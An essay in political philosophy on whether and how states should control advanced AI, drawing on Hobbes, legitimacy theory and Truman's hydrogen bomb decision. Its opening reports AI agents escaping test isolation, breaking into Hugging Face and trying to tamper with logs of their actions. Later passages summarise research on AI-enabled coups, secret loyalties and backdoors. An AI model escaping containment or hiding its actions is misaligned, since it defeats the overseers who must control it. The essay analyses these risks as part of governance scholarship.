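An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the present danger. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, which were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Hobbes would have recognised this as a breach of the peace, since one company's systems attacked another company. But the attack came nowhere near overpowering a state, and inspection and liability rules are a more obvious response than public ownership.

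The conclusion that the state must control AI also leaves open what form that control should take. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of all the country's fissile material, which is used in bombs and reactor fuel. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The government kept ownership of warheads throughout. AI is harder to license safely, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. That difference justifies much stricter security, but it would justify state ownership only if no licensed company could be made secure enough, or if the government had no other way to stop a company that was becoming too powerful.

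### The narrow corridor

Hobbes compared the state with civil war, so an increase in state power nearly always looked to him like an increase in safety. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. They warn of both an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone, and a despotic one that is too strong to resist.

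Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The state could become absent if private groups adopted AGI faster than public agencies did. Tax inspectors would face financial structures too complex to follow, and police would face synthetic identities and billions of AI agents acting for their users. Hostile groups could use the same tools to disrupt elections or organise an insurgency.

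The danger of despotism comes from cheap monitoring. An AI system could watch every street camera all day, whereas officers now look at the footage after someone reports a crime. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) identifies a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Bullock and colleagues warn that this could bring "perfect enforcement" of laws that people tolerate only because the police are lenient. Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software. The cars had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but common. Regulators could see this behaviour in the software and required Tesla to remove it, though nobody enforces the rule so strictly against human drivers.

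The word "control" therefore covers conflicting remedies. Spreading technology to competitors would help if the threat to order is one company far ahead of everyone else, but it would make things worse if the threat is thousands of people with dangerous tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. A government that invokes order has to identify which threat it means before anyone can tell whether its programme would help.

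The corridor is less useful for deciding how much state power is too much. Bullock and colleagues accept that the right balance differs between societies, and they offer no measure a minister could use to judge when a programme has gone too far. Their framework does require a fuller justification than Hobbes's argument, under which the minister need only show that a programme strengthens the state against disorder. A state that wants to stay in the corridor must also explain how citizens will be able to resist its new power.

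### Public and private AGI projects

The main argument for a public project is that companies are badly designed to hold political power. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought expects a company to make its AGI obey either the chief executive or the company's own governing bodies. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even an effective board answers to shareholders, who are a small part of society. Democratic governments have at least been tested at restraining people who hold political power. Forethought also predicts that a government would take over a private project anyway once it saw what was happening, and would do so hastily and without foreign partners. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that private companies may be unable to secure very powerful AI, but warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than leaving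 things as they are.

Forethought assumes that the first AGI project might become a world government, and lists the features that would then be more desirable. This argument is narrower than an overall case for public control. On the same assumption, Forethought also favours several governments over one, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian, and favours an interim arrangement that the members would have to renegotiate.

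Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. Rival laboratories have the expertise to spot misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good systems to the public to stay in business, which keeps everyone else from falling too far behind. A single project would lack both checks, and it would work more closely with the White House. The government could replace them with rules, such as requiring the project to let outside firms adapt and resell its models, but it could repeal those rules far more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

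This verdict depends partly on how likely AI with the wrong goals is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's researchers put the chance below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing between Western laboratories. Even then, the benefit is uncertain, because merging these laboratories might lead China to speed up.

Some designs between private competition and a single state project fit the order argument better than either. In one, a central project trains and tests the basic models but must share near-best versions with several companies. In another, private laboratories continue their work but need a public body's approval before they train a much more capable system. Both designs let the state stop a private party while leaving organisations outside the state that understand the technology well enough to notice if officials abuse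 it.

### When the protector becomes the threat

Locke thought it absurd to escape the violence of equals by submitting to an absolute ruler, which he compared to avoiding polecats and foxes by being devoured by lions. Hobbes's answer was that a monarch's wealth and strength come from his subjects, so a ruler who ruins them also ruins himself. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, Hobbes considered whether an army could make people obey and asked, "But what shall force the army?" He concluded that the power of the mighty rests on what people believe.

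Advanced AI could undo both parts of this answer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how governments depend on the people who staff their armies and police. A government that treats those people or their families too badly risks a coup, or having nobody defend it when others rebel. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. If machines do their work, both restraints weaken, and better surveillance may let the government stop a protest before it begins. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages would also have less reason to keep its citizens productive and content. The paper compares such a state with those that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people.

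Soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders, but this restraint is unreliable. In August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed. Two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but China's leaders replaced him and sent the army in. Refusal works when enough people refuse at once, and full automation would leave almost no one able to refuse.

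Developers could instead build machines that refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened conscripts would. Someone has to decide which orders the machines refuse, and who that should be was part of the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. Commanders have good reason not to leave that decision to a supplier. But they also have reason to remove restraints that citizens would want to keep, so it would be better for a legislature to write the rules than for either of them to do it.

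Several papers examine how a small group might use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), identify three routes: leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, insiders could build in secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers attacks on an existing automated army through a hidden backdoor, an insider's instructions or a foreign cyberattack, as well as a "self-coup", in which officeholders take powers they have no right to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system.

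These are forecasts, and nobody has yet seized a country this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the fair point that concentrated power does not by itself prove that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how the power would do harm and why the usual corrections would fail. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain why the corrections would fail, since many of them depend on people whom automation would replace.

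State control therefore reduces the risk that a company will seize power but increases the risk that officials will. Defenders can reply that voters can remove officials but not a chief executive. That reply is strong in a democracy with human soldiers and independent courts, but it gets weaker as the state automates. Kulveit and colleagues describe the general problem as a shifted burden, in which people who use the state to fix a failure elsewhere come to depend on it more, possibly just as it needs them less. By its own argument, then, a government that takes control of AI to keep order has a reason to limit how far it automates its army and police.

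### Order between states

Hobbes's argument mostly doesn't apply to relations between states, as the Australian scholar Hedley Bull explained in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). States have no government above them, yet they usually recognise each other's independence, keep most agreements and exchange ambassadors. Bull called this international order, meaning a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of a society of states. These goals include the survival of that society, the independence of its members and peace as the normal condition between them.

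States can manage this without a sovereign because they are less vulnerable than people. A person can be killed by another while he sleeps, but few states could destroy another in a single blow. Hobbes noticed that kings who stand armed against each other like gladiators still protect their subjects' industry.

Bull considered the balance of power important to international order because it prevents any one state from conquering the rest. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would end that balance, so a programme that seeks such an advantage would threaten international order even if its owners wanted peace and it ensured perfect public safety at home.

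Moving AI from companies to the state can have this effect before anyone achieves such a lead. A government can restrain a company on its territory, as Forethought points out, but nothing comparable restrains a project that the government runs itself. State control thus reassures citizens worried about a powerful company but removes a restraint that foreigners may have relied on. They could respond by arming themselves, as in any security dilemma. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers whether China might speed up its own work, try harder to steal the models or blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Chan and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, fear a pre-emptive attack, and any order gained at home would not last long in a war.

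Some measures strengthen control at home without alarming other countries. In 1962 the United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could use the weapons without a code. The locks protected against rogue officers and thieves without posing a new threat to the Soviet Union. The closest equivalents in AI are guarding model weights against theft and testing systems for loss of control.

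A central AGI project is much harder to make reassuring. *AGI and World Government* recommends that its members share the benefits with outsiders and credibly assure them that their sovereignty will be respected. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers such a project to the other feasible options, but warns that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. Adding members would allow more governments to object from inside, but it would also make the coalition stronger, particularly if it included the whole chip supply chain, and leave fewer outsiders able to resist it. Hobbes thought that agreements "without the sword" were only words, and after an intelligence explosion no outsider might be strong enough to hold the coalition to its promises.

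### A duty to protect

The order argument establishes that a state has a duty to protect people from private parties armed with advanced AI. To fulfill that duty, the state has to know roughly what the leading laboratories are building, be able to stop a dangerous project, and prevent theft of the most capable models. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their systems are improving, and what incidents have occurred internally. The need for order gives Congress a much stronger reason to require such reporting by law than to fund a central AGI project.

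To justify a central project on grounds of order, a government would have to show that a private party could overpower the state despite inspections, licences and the power to halt a training run. It would also have to show that the project would not create a worse danger at home or abroad. Programmes with other aims need a different justification. For example, the Genesis Mission's work on materials and energy may be well worth the money, but it does little to protect the state from a private army.

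The duty also rules out some programmes. If a president built AI systems loyal to him personally, or replaced every soldier who might refuse an unlawful order, he could prevent any private party from overpowering the state, but citizens would lose the protection that gave them a reason to obey the state.

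## Legitimacy and the right to decide

A state's duty to protect people from advanced AI gives officials a reason to act, but it doesn't settle who may choose between an inspection regime, a central AGI project and an agreement with China. Legitimacy is the right to make that choice and to hold people to it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replied to experts who think that knowing best entitles them to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a doctor with a duty to treat a patient still needs the patient's permission to operate, even if the operation is plainly the best option.

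### Lawful, popular and effective

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) separates two judgements that philosophers often treat as one. Justifying the state means answering objections to it, mainly by showing that some type of state is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Legitimacy is a particular state's right, in relation to particular people, to be the only body that imposes binding duties on them, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. Simmons follows Locke in thinking that a state gets this right from its subjects' free consent.

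A foreign army could install by force a state that protects everyone in its territory and does nothing else. That state could be exactly the sort a philosopher would justify, but on this view it would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects. An AI programme could have the same defect. If a few officials secretly built a superintelligence and it kept the country safe for fifty years, everyone would have reason to be glad, but the officials would still have had no right to take the risk.

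Legality alone doesn't give a state the right to rule. South Africa's parliament followed the country's own procedures when it passed the apartheid laws, but that gave it no right to rule a black majority that could not vote. Popular acceptance isn't enough either, although most social scientists since Weber have called a regime legitimate if its subjects accept it. That definition helps to predict whether people will obey. Simmons objects that, as a moral standard, it lets a state create its own right to rule by indoctrinating people, and turns a claim about the state's rights into a claim about its subjects' feelings.

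Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri expects AI systems to meet the same resistance however well they perform. This is useful to a regulator who wants cooperation, but a government that frightened its citizens into accepting an AI programme could also meet the descriptive standard.

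Simmons's own standard has the opposite fault. He accepts that no existing state meets it, because hardly anyone has freely consented to the state they live in. The standard therefore cannot distinguish an AI programme that a legislature approved from one that a general started on his own.

The British political theorist David Beetham offered a more usable approach in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991). He judged power at three levels and named the kind of failure at each.

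| Level | What legitimate power needs | Beetham's name for failure | How an AI programme could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The powerful got and use their power by established rules | Illegitimacy | A president seizes a data centre without a statute |
| Shared beliefs | Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules | Legitimacy deficit | The law lets one official approve a superintelligence, but citizens think only a legislature should |
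| Expressed consent | People act in ways that show consent, such as voting or swearing an oath | Delegitimation | Engineers resign in large numbers and voters join protests |

Beetham thought Weber had made legitimacy too much a matter of opinion. For Beetham, power over people is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", and their belief that it is legitimate is not enough. Abiri cites him for the simpler, weaker test of widespread acceptance. A poll on whether people trust the president on AI measures acceptance. To apply Beetham's second level, a pollster would have to ask who people think may make a given decision about AI, then compare the answers with how the government actually made it.

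The available polling does little of this. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. Most thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. These answers are consistent if people want the country to lead without taking great risks. They are evidence against public support for a race that sacrifices safety, but they don't show whether Americans would support a state-run project or whom they would trust to approve one.

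### Williams's demand and his critics

Williams's basic legitimation demand is that a state justify its power to each person subject to it. The demand arises from the state's claim that people ought to obey it. A gang that takes a shopkeeper's money only needs him to be afraid, but a state that taxes him also claims that he would be wrong to refuse. If the state can support that claim only with force, it is subjecting him to the kind of coercion people wanted a state to prevent.

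The justification has to make sense to its audience as a reason to obey, given the society they live in. Williams thought that some earlier states were legitimate without being liberal, but that under modern conditions only a liberal state could meet this demand. An appeal to the country's total security does not automatically meet it. If a security-driven programme bars an engineer born in China from working in her own field, she needs more of a justification than that the country as a whole is safer.

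Williams added what he called the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced that acceptance. Suppose a ministry uses secrecy laws to hide every report that doubts the Chinese threat, then cites the alarmed public's support for its programme. That support is poor evidence of legitimacy because the ministry manufactured it. Ministers may still argue for their policies, since opponents can answer them. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. This is hard to answer in advance, but officials who would be afraid to let the public find out have good reason to think people would.

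Williams wanted a theory of legitimacy that came from politics itself, without borrowing from a moral theory. The political theorist Matt Sleat argued in 2010 that Williams had relied on a moral assumption anyway. A state could keep order by satisfying its powerful subjects and terrorising the rest. Sleat argued that to say the state also owes the weak a justification is to assume that everyone has equal worth, a moral belief central to liberalism.

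Voinea, in *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics*, replies that Sleat has misread the scope of the demand, because a state owes a justification only to people over whom it claims authority. The Spartans enslaved the helots, held them by open force and treated them as enemies. They claimed no authority over the helots, so on Williams's account they owed them no justification, and Williams did not need to assume that Spartans and helots were equals. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, also defends Williams, arguing that critics mischaracterise the demand when they accuse him of making tacit moral claims, assuming that politics rests on consensus, and having an unrealistically moral idea of what it is to rule.

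Voinea's reply to Sleat succeeds, but she goes too far in letting the state decide who counts as a political subject. A government could then escape the demand by declaring a minority to be enemies. That conflicts with her own example, in which Turkey lacks legitimacy for its Kurdish citizens because it treats them as internal enemies. It would be better to decide who counts by looking at what the state does. If it taxes people, conscripts them and punishes them as lawbreakers, it claims authority over them, whatever it calls them. On that reading, the demand covers everyone at home who pays for an AI programme or could go to prison for revealing its secrets.

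The dispute over whether the realist version of the demand is fully free of morality matters less in practice than it seems to. A reader who already believes that people have equal worth can accept the demand on moral grounds. The realist version is useful because it also binds a ruler who doesn't share that belief but still expects people to think they ought to obey him.

### A fair way of deciding

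A government may be able to justify several programmes to its citizens, and someone still has to choose one. Democratic theorists say that the right to choose comes from a fair procedure. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. He argues that giving them an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. A citizen who loses the vote and then overrides the result treats her own judgement as worth more than other people's.

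If a well-meaning council of experts ran an AI programme, explained itself to every citizen and convinced them, it would go a long way towards meeting Williams's demand. On Christiano's account, the council would still lack authority, because the citizens had no part in making the decisions.

Estlund objects that fairness alone can't give a vote its authority. A coin toss is fair, but nobody thinks it should decide whether to build superintelligence. He also requires a procedure that tends to do better than chance, on grounds that no reasonable point of view would reject. A bad decision can still have authority if it comes from a good procedure, as when an honest jury convicts an innocent man. But legislators who vote on an AI programme without seeing the evidence do little better than chance, even if they were fairly elected.

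A procedure's authority also has limits. Christiano thinks that a majority loses its authority if it strips a minority of equal rights, since that authority came from treating people as equals. A separate problem is whether any vote can authorise a serious risk to people who had no part in it. Thomas Aquinas put the ruler's authority first among his conditions for a just war, but Rita Floyd's just securitisation theory has no such criterion.

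### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to start a fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

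The advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the State Department's counsellor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commission's intelligence staff and several other military officers. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Designers could make the weapon as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, so only the means of delivery limited its size. In the same report, the members called for more atomic bombs suitable for the battlefield, but none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super.

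The committee's members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex that said the United States should never build it. They thought its danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought that if the Soviets used one, the United States could respond with comparable effect using its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a second annex that called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but favoured a more conditional policy. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and thought existing methods would probably detect a test by any country that broke it. The whole committee wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy.

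In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission told him that he had to decide whether to develop the bomb. They normally settled weapons questions with the Defense Department, but they thought the implications of this one were too far-reaching. They had spoken informally to people in the State and Defense departments and to members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commissioners disagreed about what Truman should do. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about arms control and, if that failed and the military agreed, to go ahead with the bomb and announce it.

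Supporters of the hydrogen bomb made a short and powerful case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not. Strauss argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that it was unwise to give up any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have.

Almost nobody outside these circles knew there was a decision to make. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *the leak that brought the h bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) describes the debate as entirely secret at first. It leaked in November when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the joint committee, said on television, while arguing for tighter secrecy, that American scientists were trying to make a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Time magazine treated the resulting rumours as "an exciting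 bit of atomic gossip".

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. They met on 31 January 1950. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that Acheson and Johnson wanted to proceed at full speed and Lilienthal was opposed. They then saw Truman for about seven minutes. According to a State Department official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

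Truman's announcement that afternoon was a few sentences long. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. The word "continue" made a major decision sound routine. He did not mention that his scientific advisers had opposed it, or why. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, which an online archive lists as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he ordered officials to release nothing further about the weapon without his approval.

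Formally, Truman had approved only work to find out whether the bomb was feasible. In a passage quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the officials who recommended this asked whether such a programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test. The question mattered because the scientific advisers had already explained that the only way to find out whether the bomb worked was to build one and explode it.

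### Was it Truman's to decide?

Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a useful test because it had most of the qualities that people mistake for legitimacy. It was lawful, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the president control over the production of atomic weapons. It was also popular, and Gallup found a large majority in favour early in 1950. It may even have been right, since Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

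The democratic case for the decision is that voters had elected Truman to take charge of the country's defence. He consulted the advisers the law provided, and they gave him both sides. Congress later funded the programme, and voters could have punished his party if they disapproved. Truman therefore had more authority to decide than the scientists did. If Oppenheimer's committee had been able to stop the bomb, eight unelected men would have settled the question for the whole country.

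But neither the House nor the Senate debated the question before Truman decided it. The members of Congress who knew about it sat on one committee, and the commissioners reported that a group of them had just returned enthusiastic from a tour of the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos. Voters heard a rumour and then an announcement. The first full test took place three days before the next presidential election, in which Truman was not a candidate. Truman had the legal right to decide, but he used it in a way that kept almost everyone else from taking part, even though there had been three months for a debate.

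The public's support also counts for less than its size suggests. People who told Gallup they favoured the bomb had not read the arguments against it, because the government had classified them. Under Williams's critical theory principle, that support would carry real weight only if it would have survived the disclosure of those arguments. It might well have survived, because fear of the Soviet Union was strong and the case for matching an enemy's weapons is easy to grasp.

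### Approving secrecy in public

Secrecy creates a problem for every account of legitimacy based on consent or fair procedure. Simmons holds that consent doesn't bind people who gave it without the relevant information, and an uninformed vote has a similar weakness. Yet some policies fail if everyone knows about them. For example, a government that published the vulnerabilities its AI had found in the power grid would help attackers exploit them.

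The political theorist Dennis Thompson examined this conflict in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). One partial solution is to publish the general policy but hide the details, as when drivers know that the police use unmarked cars but not which ones. Another is to keep a decision secret and disclose it later, so that citizens can hold officials to account. Delayed disclosure is a poor solution for AI programmes that may do something irreversible. Voters can punish a government for a foolish contract ten years later, but they could do little about a system that had already escaped control.

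Thompson's main proposal is that officials may keep a secret only if people have approved that kind of secrecy in an open process. Citizens and their representatives would decide publicly what sorts of facts officials may hide, for how long, and who will check, without needing to know the secrets themselves.

The secrecy around the hydrogen bomb partly passes this test. Congress had openly decided in the Atomic Energy Act that information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons should be secret. That covered the method of igniting the deuterium, which the scientific advisers also wanted to leave out of any public statement. It is much less clear that Congress meant to hide the fact that the country faced a choice. The commissioners told Truman that the general principles were so well known that public discussion would reveal no secrets. One of them, Henry Smyth, wrote that the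 decision "cannot and should not be secret".

The one respectable reason for keeping the choice secret was that Dean and Strauss wanted to sound out the Soviet government privately, and a public row might have ruined the attempt. This would have justified some weeks of silence if Truman had made the approach, but he didn't. Senator Brien McMahon, the joint committee's chairman, had his staff study the hydrogen bomb and international control in the autumn of 1949, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) printed background material for the public only after the decision.

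A central AGI project could follow the same division. Its model weights and training methods are like the ignition mechanism, and a legislature could openly agree to keep them secret. The project's existence, purpose and cost, and the risks its own experts expect, are like the choice Truman faced. Rivals would probably detect the project anyway, so hiding these facts would mainly keep them from the country's own citizens.

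Critics of Thompson can point out that approval of a category may be almost meaningless. If a legislature agrees that "intelligence activities" may be secret, officials can put nearly anything under that heading. The usual answer is to let a few trusted legislators see the details, but they may learn less than the public supposes. The Federation of American Scientists later described a January 1949 speech in which McMahon, who had written much of the Atomic Energy Act, said he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. Thompson's proposal therefore depends on narrow categories and on overseers with a right to see the files, since without both, public approval would let officials keep almost anything secret.

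Before approving a secret programme, citizens should also consider the security measures it would require. The Nation's *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb* recalls that the magazine's editors opposed the bomb in 1950 because protecting it would require a vast security apparatus and repressive measures. An AI project that needs strict protection from spies would bring background checks, limits on publication and prosecutions for leaks. These restrict the criticism that citizens need to judge the project, so a legislature ought to vote on these measures and the programme together.

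### What a state owes to foreigners

The commissioners warned Truman that the radioactivity from perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. He therefore had some warning, when he made the decision, that it could affect people who had never voted for him.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but the United States kept testing there until 1958.

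Williams's demand gives an odd result here. The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so it claimed authority over the islanders and owed them a justification. It claimed no authority over the fishermen, though the same fallout poisoned them. The fishermen could still make the ordinary moral complaint that the Americans had injured them. But if legitimacy concerns only those whom a state claims to rule, they could not complain that the Americans had failed to consult them.

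Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) suggests a way to include foreigners. He analyses power as the ability to shape other people's lives, and thinks we should count the risks the powerful expose people to as well as the harm they do. He measures power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it touches and how many people one actor holds it over. By this measure, a state that runs an AI system that might escape control and kill people worldwide has enormous power, even over people who have never heard of it. If power over others needs a justification, that state owes one to foreigners too.

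Some theorists go further and say that outsiders should have a voice. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state which uses force to keep foreigners out owes them a part in deciding its border policy. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a vote to everyone whom a decision might affect would mean giving virtually everyone in the world a vote on everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone.

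Giving outsiders a full vote is also unattractive in security matters, because it would let the Chinese government block American defences in the name of citizens who cannot vote it out. Goodin thought that where states can't include outsiders, they could at least compensate those they harm. Compensation works for a polluted river or a sunken boat, but nobody could pay it after a catastrophe that killed most people.

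A state can consult foreigners without giving them a veto. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to explain himself to "the American public, and the world", and to invite other governments to join a pledge. For an AI project, a state could publish its assessment of the risk to foreigners, let outside experts examine it, and answer objections before a dangerous training run. Foreigners would then have a chance to show that the assessment was wrong.

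The claim to a voice is stronger if the project aims at a decisive strategic advantage. A state that succeeded could make rules for the rest of the world. It would then be claiming authority over people who are now foreigners, and under Williams's demand it would owe each of them a justification. Their agreement would be worth little by then, because they could not resist the state's power. The state would have to seek their agreement before it had the advantage, while they could still refuse.

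### Would an allied project be more legitimate?

A state can give some outsiders a voice by including them in the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares building advanced AI through private companies, a national project, or a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. Belfield ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, the national project second and private companies last. He considers a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits broadly.

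Belfield argues that AI may change societies so deeply that it requires democratic consent, and that several elected governments can supply more of this than one. An allied project would also be harder to hide. Parliaments in several countries would debate the cost, and allies would want evidence before they took part. Belfield thinks this would make it harder for a leader to take a very risky decision alone. He ranks the allied project last for feasibility. He also ranks it below a national project for security, because more partners would give spies more opportunities.

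The legitimacy argument gets weaker when he describes how the project would probably work. He expects Washington to make the main decisions itself after notifying or consulting its partners, because it would not want to be outvoted. Allies could raise concerns or leave. If he is right, Dutch and Japanese voters would be represented only through governments that Washington had listened to, which is better than no say but well short of an equal one. The allies' best source of influence is their control of things the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but that influence would shrink once the project had its chips.

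Most of the world's people would also remain outside the partnership. An alliance of democracies can claim to speak for its own citizens, but adding Britain and Japan to the project does not authorise it to put people in Brazil or Nigeria at risk. Belfield supports the partnership partly because it would share benefits widely. This could give such countries a reason to welcome it, but accepting a share of the benefits would not mean they had agreed to the risks.

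Belfield, who uses the Manhattan Project as a warning, slightly overstates the case in saying that Britain and Canada had no part in its decisions. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither the United States nor Britain would use the bomb against third parties without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Congress did not know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which cut Britain off from American atomic research. McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the act in that form if it had known. An ally that wants a lasting say in an AI project would be wise to insist on a public treaty that Congress has read and approved.

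## The ethics of preparing weapons in peacetime

No state has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war, but the tests that followed Truman's decision to develop it killed a Japanese fisherman and contaminated inhabited islands. Preparing a weapon can therefore harm people even if nobody uses it in war. Preparation also makes some later wars easier to start and frightens other states into arming.

Traditional just war thinking judges when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). A newer part, called just preparation or *jus ante bellum*, judges how states arm and prepare before any war. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that military AI makes this newer part urgent, because designers build legal interpretations and value judgements into software long before a battle. An engineer might set the confidence level at which a program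 marks a person as a fighter, and an officer who relies on the program ten years later may not know that anyone made that choice.

Lubin identifies four kinds of preparation: developing and stockpiling arms, placing forces in advance, gathering intelligence and training soldiers. Placing forces in advance includes hiding malicious software in a rival's networks during peacetime. He finds that the UN Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law do little to regulate any of the four. The law therefore gives a government little help in keeping a promise to use its weapons justly, and its successors may not share that commitment.

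### Forge's case against weapons research

The philosopher John Forge became interested in weapons research through the atomic bomb, which many scientists had begun for use against Germany and then saw dropped on Japan. He believes that all weapons research is wrong. His argument in Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, has these steps:

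1. Weapons research creates new means of harming people.
2. Harming people is wrong unless there is good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm.
3. Providing the means to harm needs the same justification.
4. Defence or deterrence can justify making weapons for a particular conflict.
5. A design outlasts that conflict, and others can build from it at times and places its designer can't foresee.
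6. So a designer can never have the justification she needs.

Forge thinks Soviet factories were right to build T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany. But Soviet forces used tanks of the same design to crush uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. His other example is a rifle that Paul Mauser designed in 1898. German killing squads carried it when they murdered at least a million people in the Soviet Union after the 1941 invasion. Forge holds Mauser responsible for providing a means to kill, but not for those murders.

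Forge was once less strict. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he already denied that any weapon is inherently defensive, but allowed research if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. He now thinks no designer can have that assurance.

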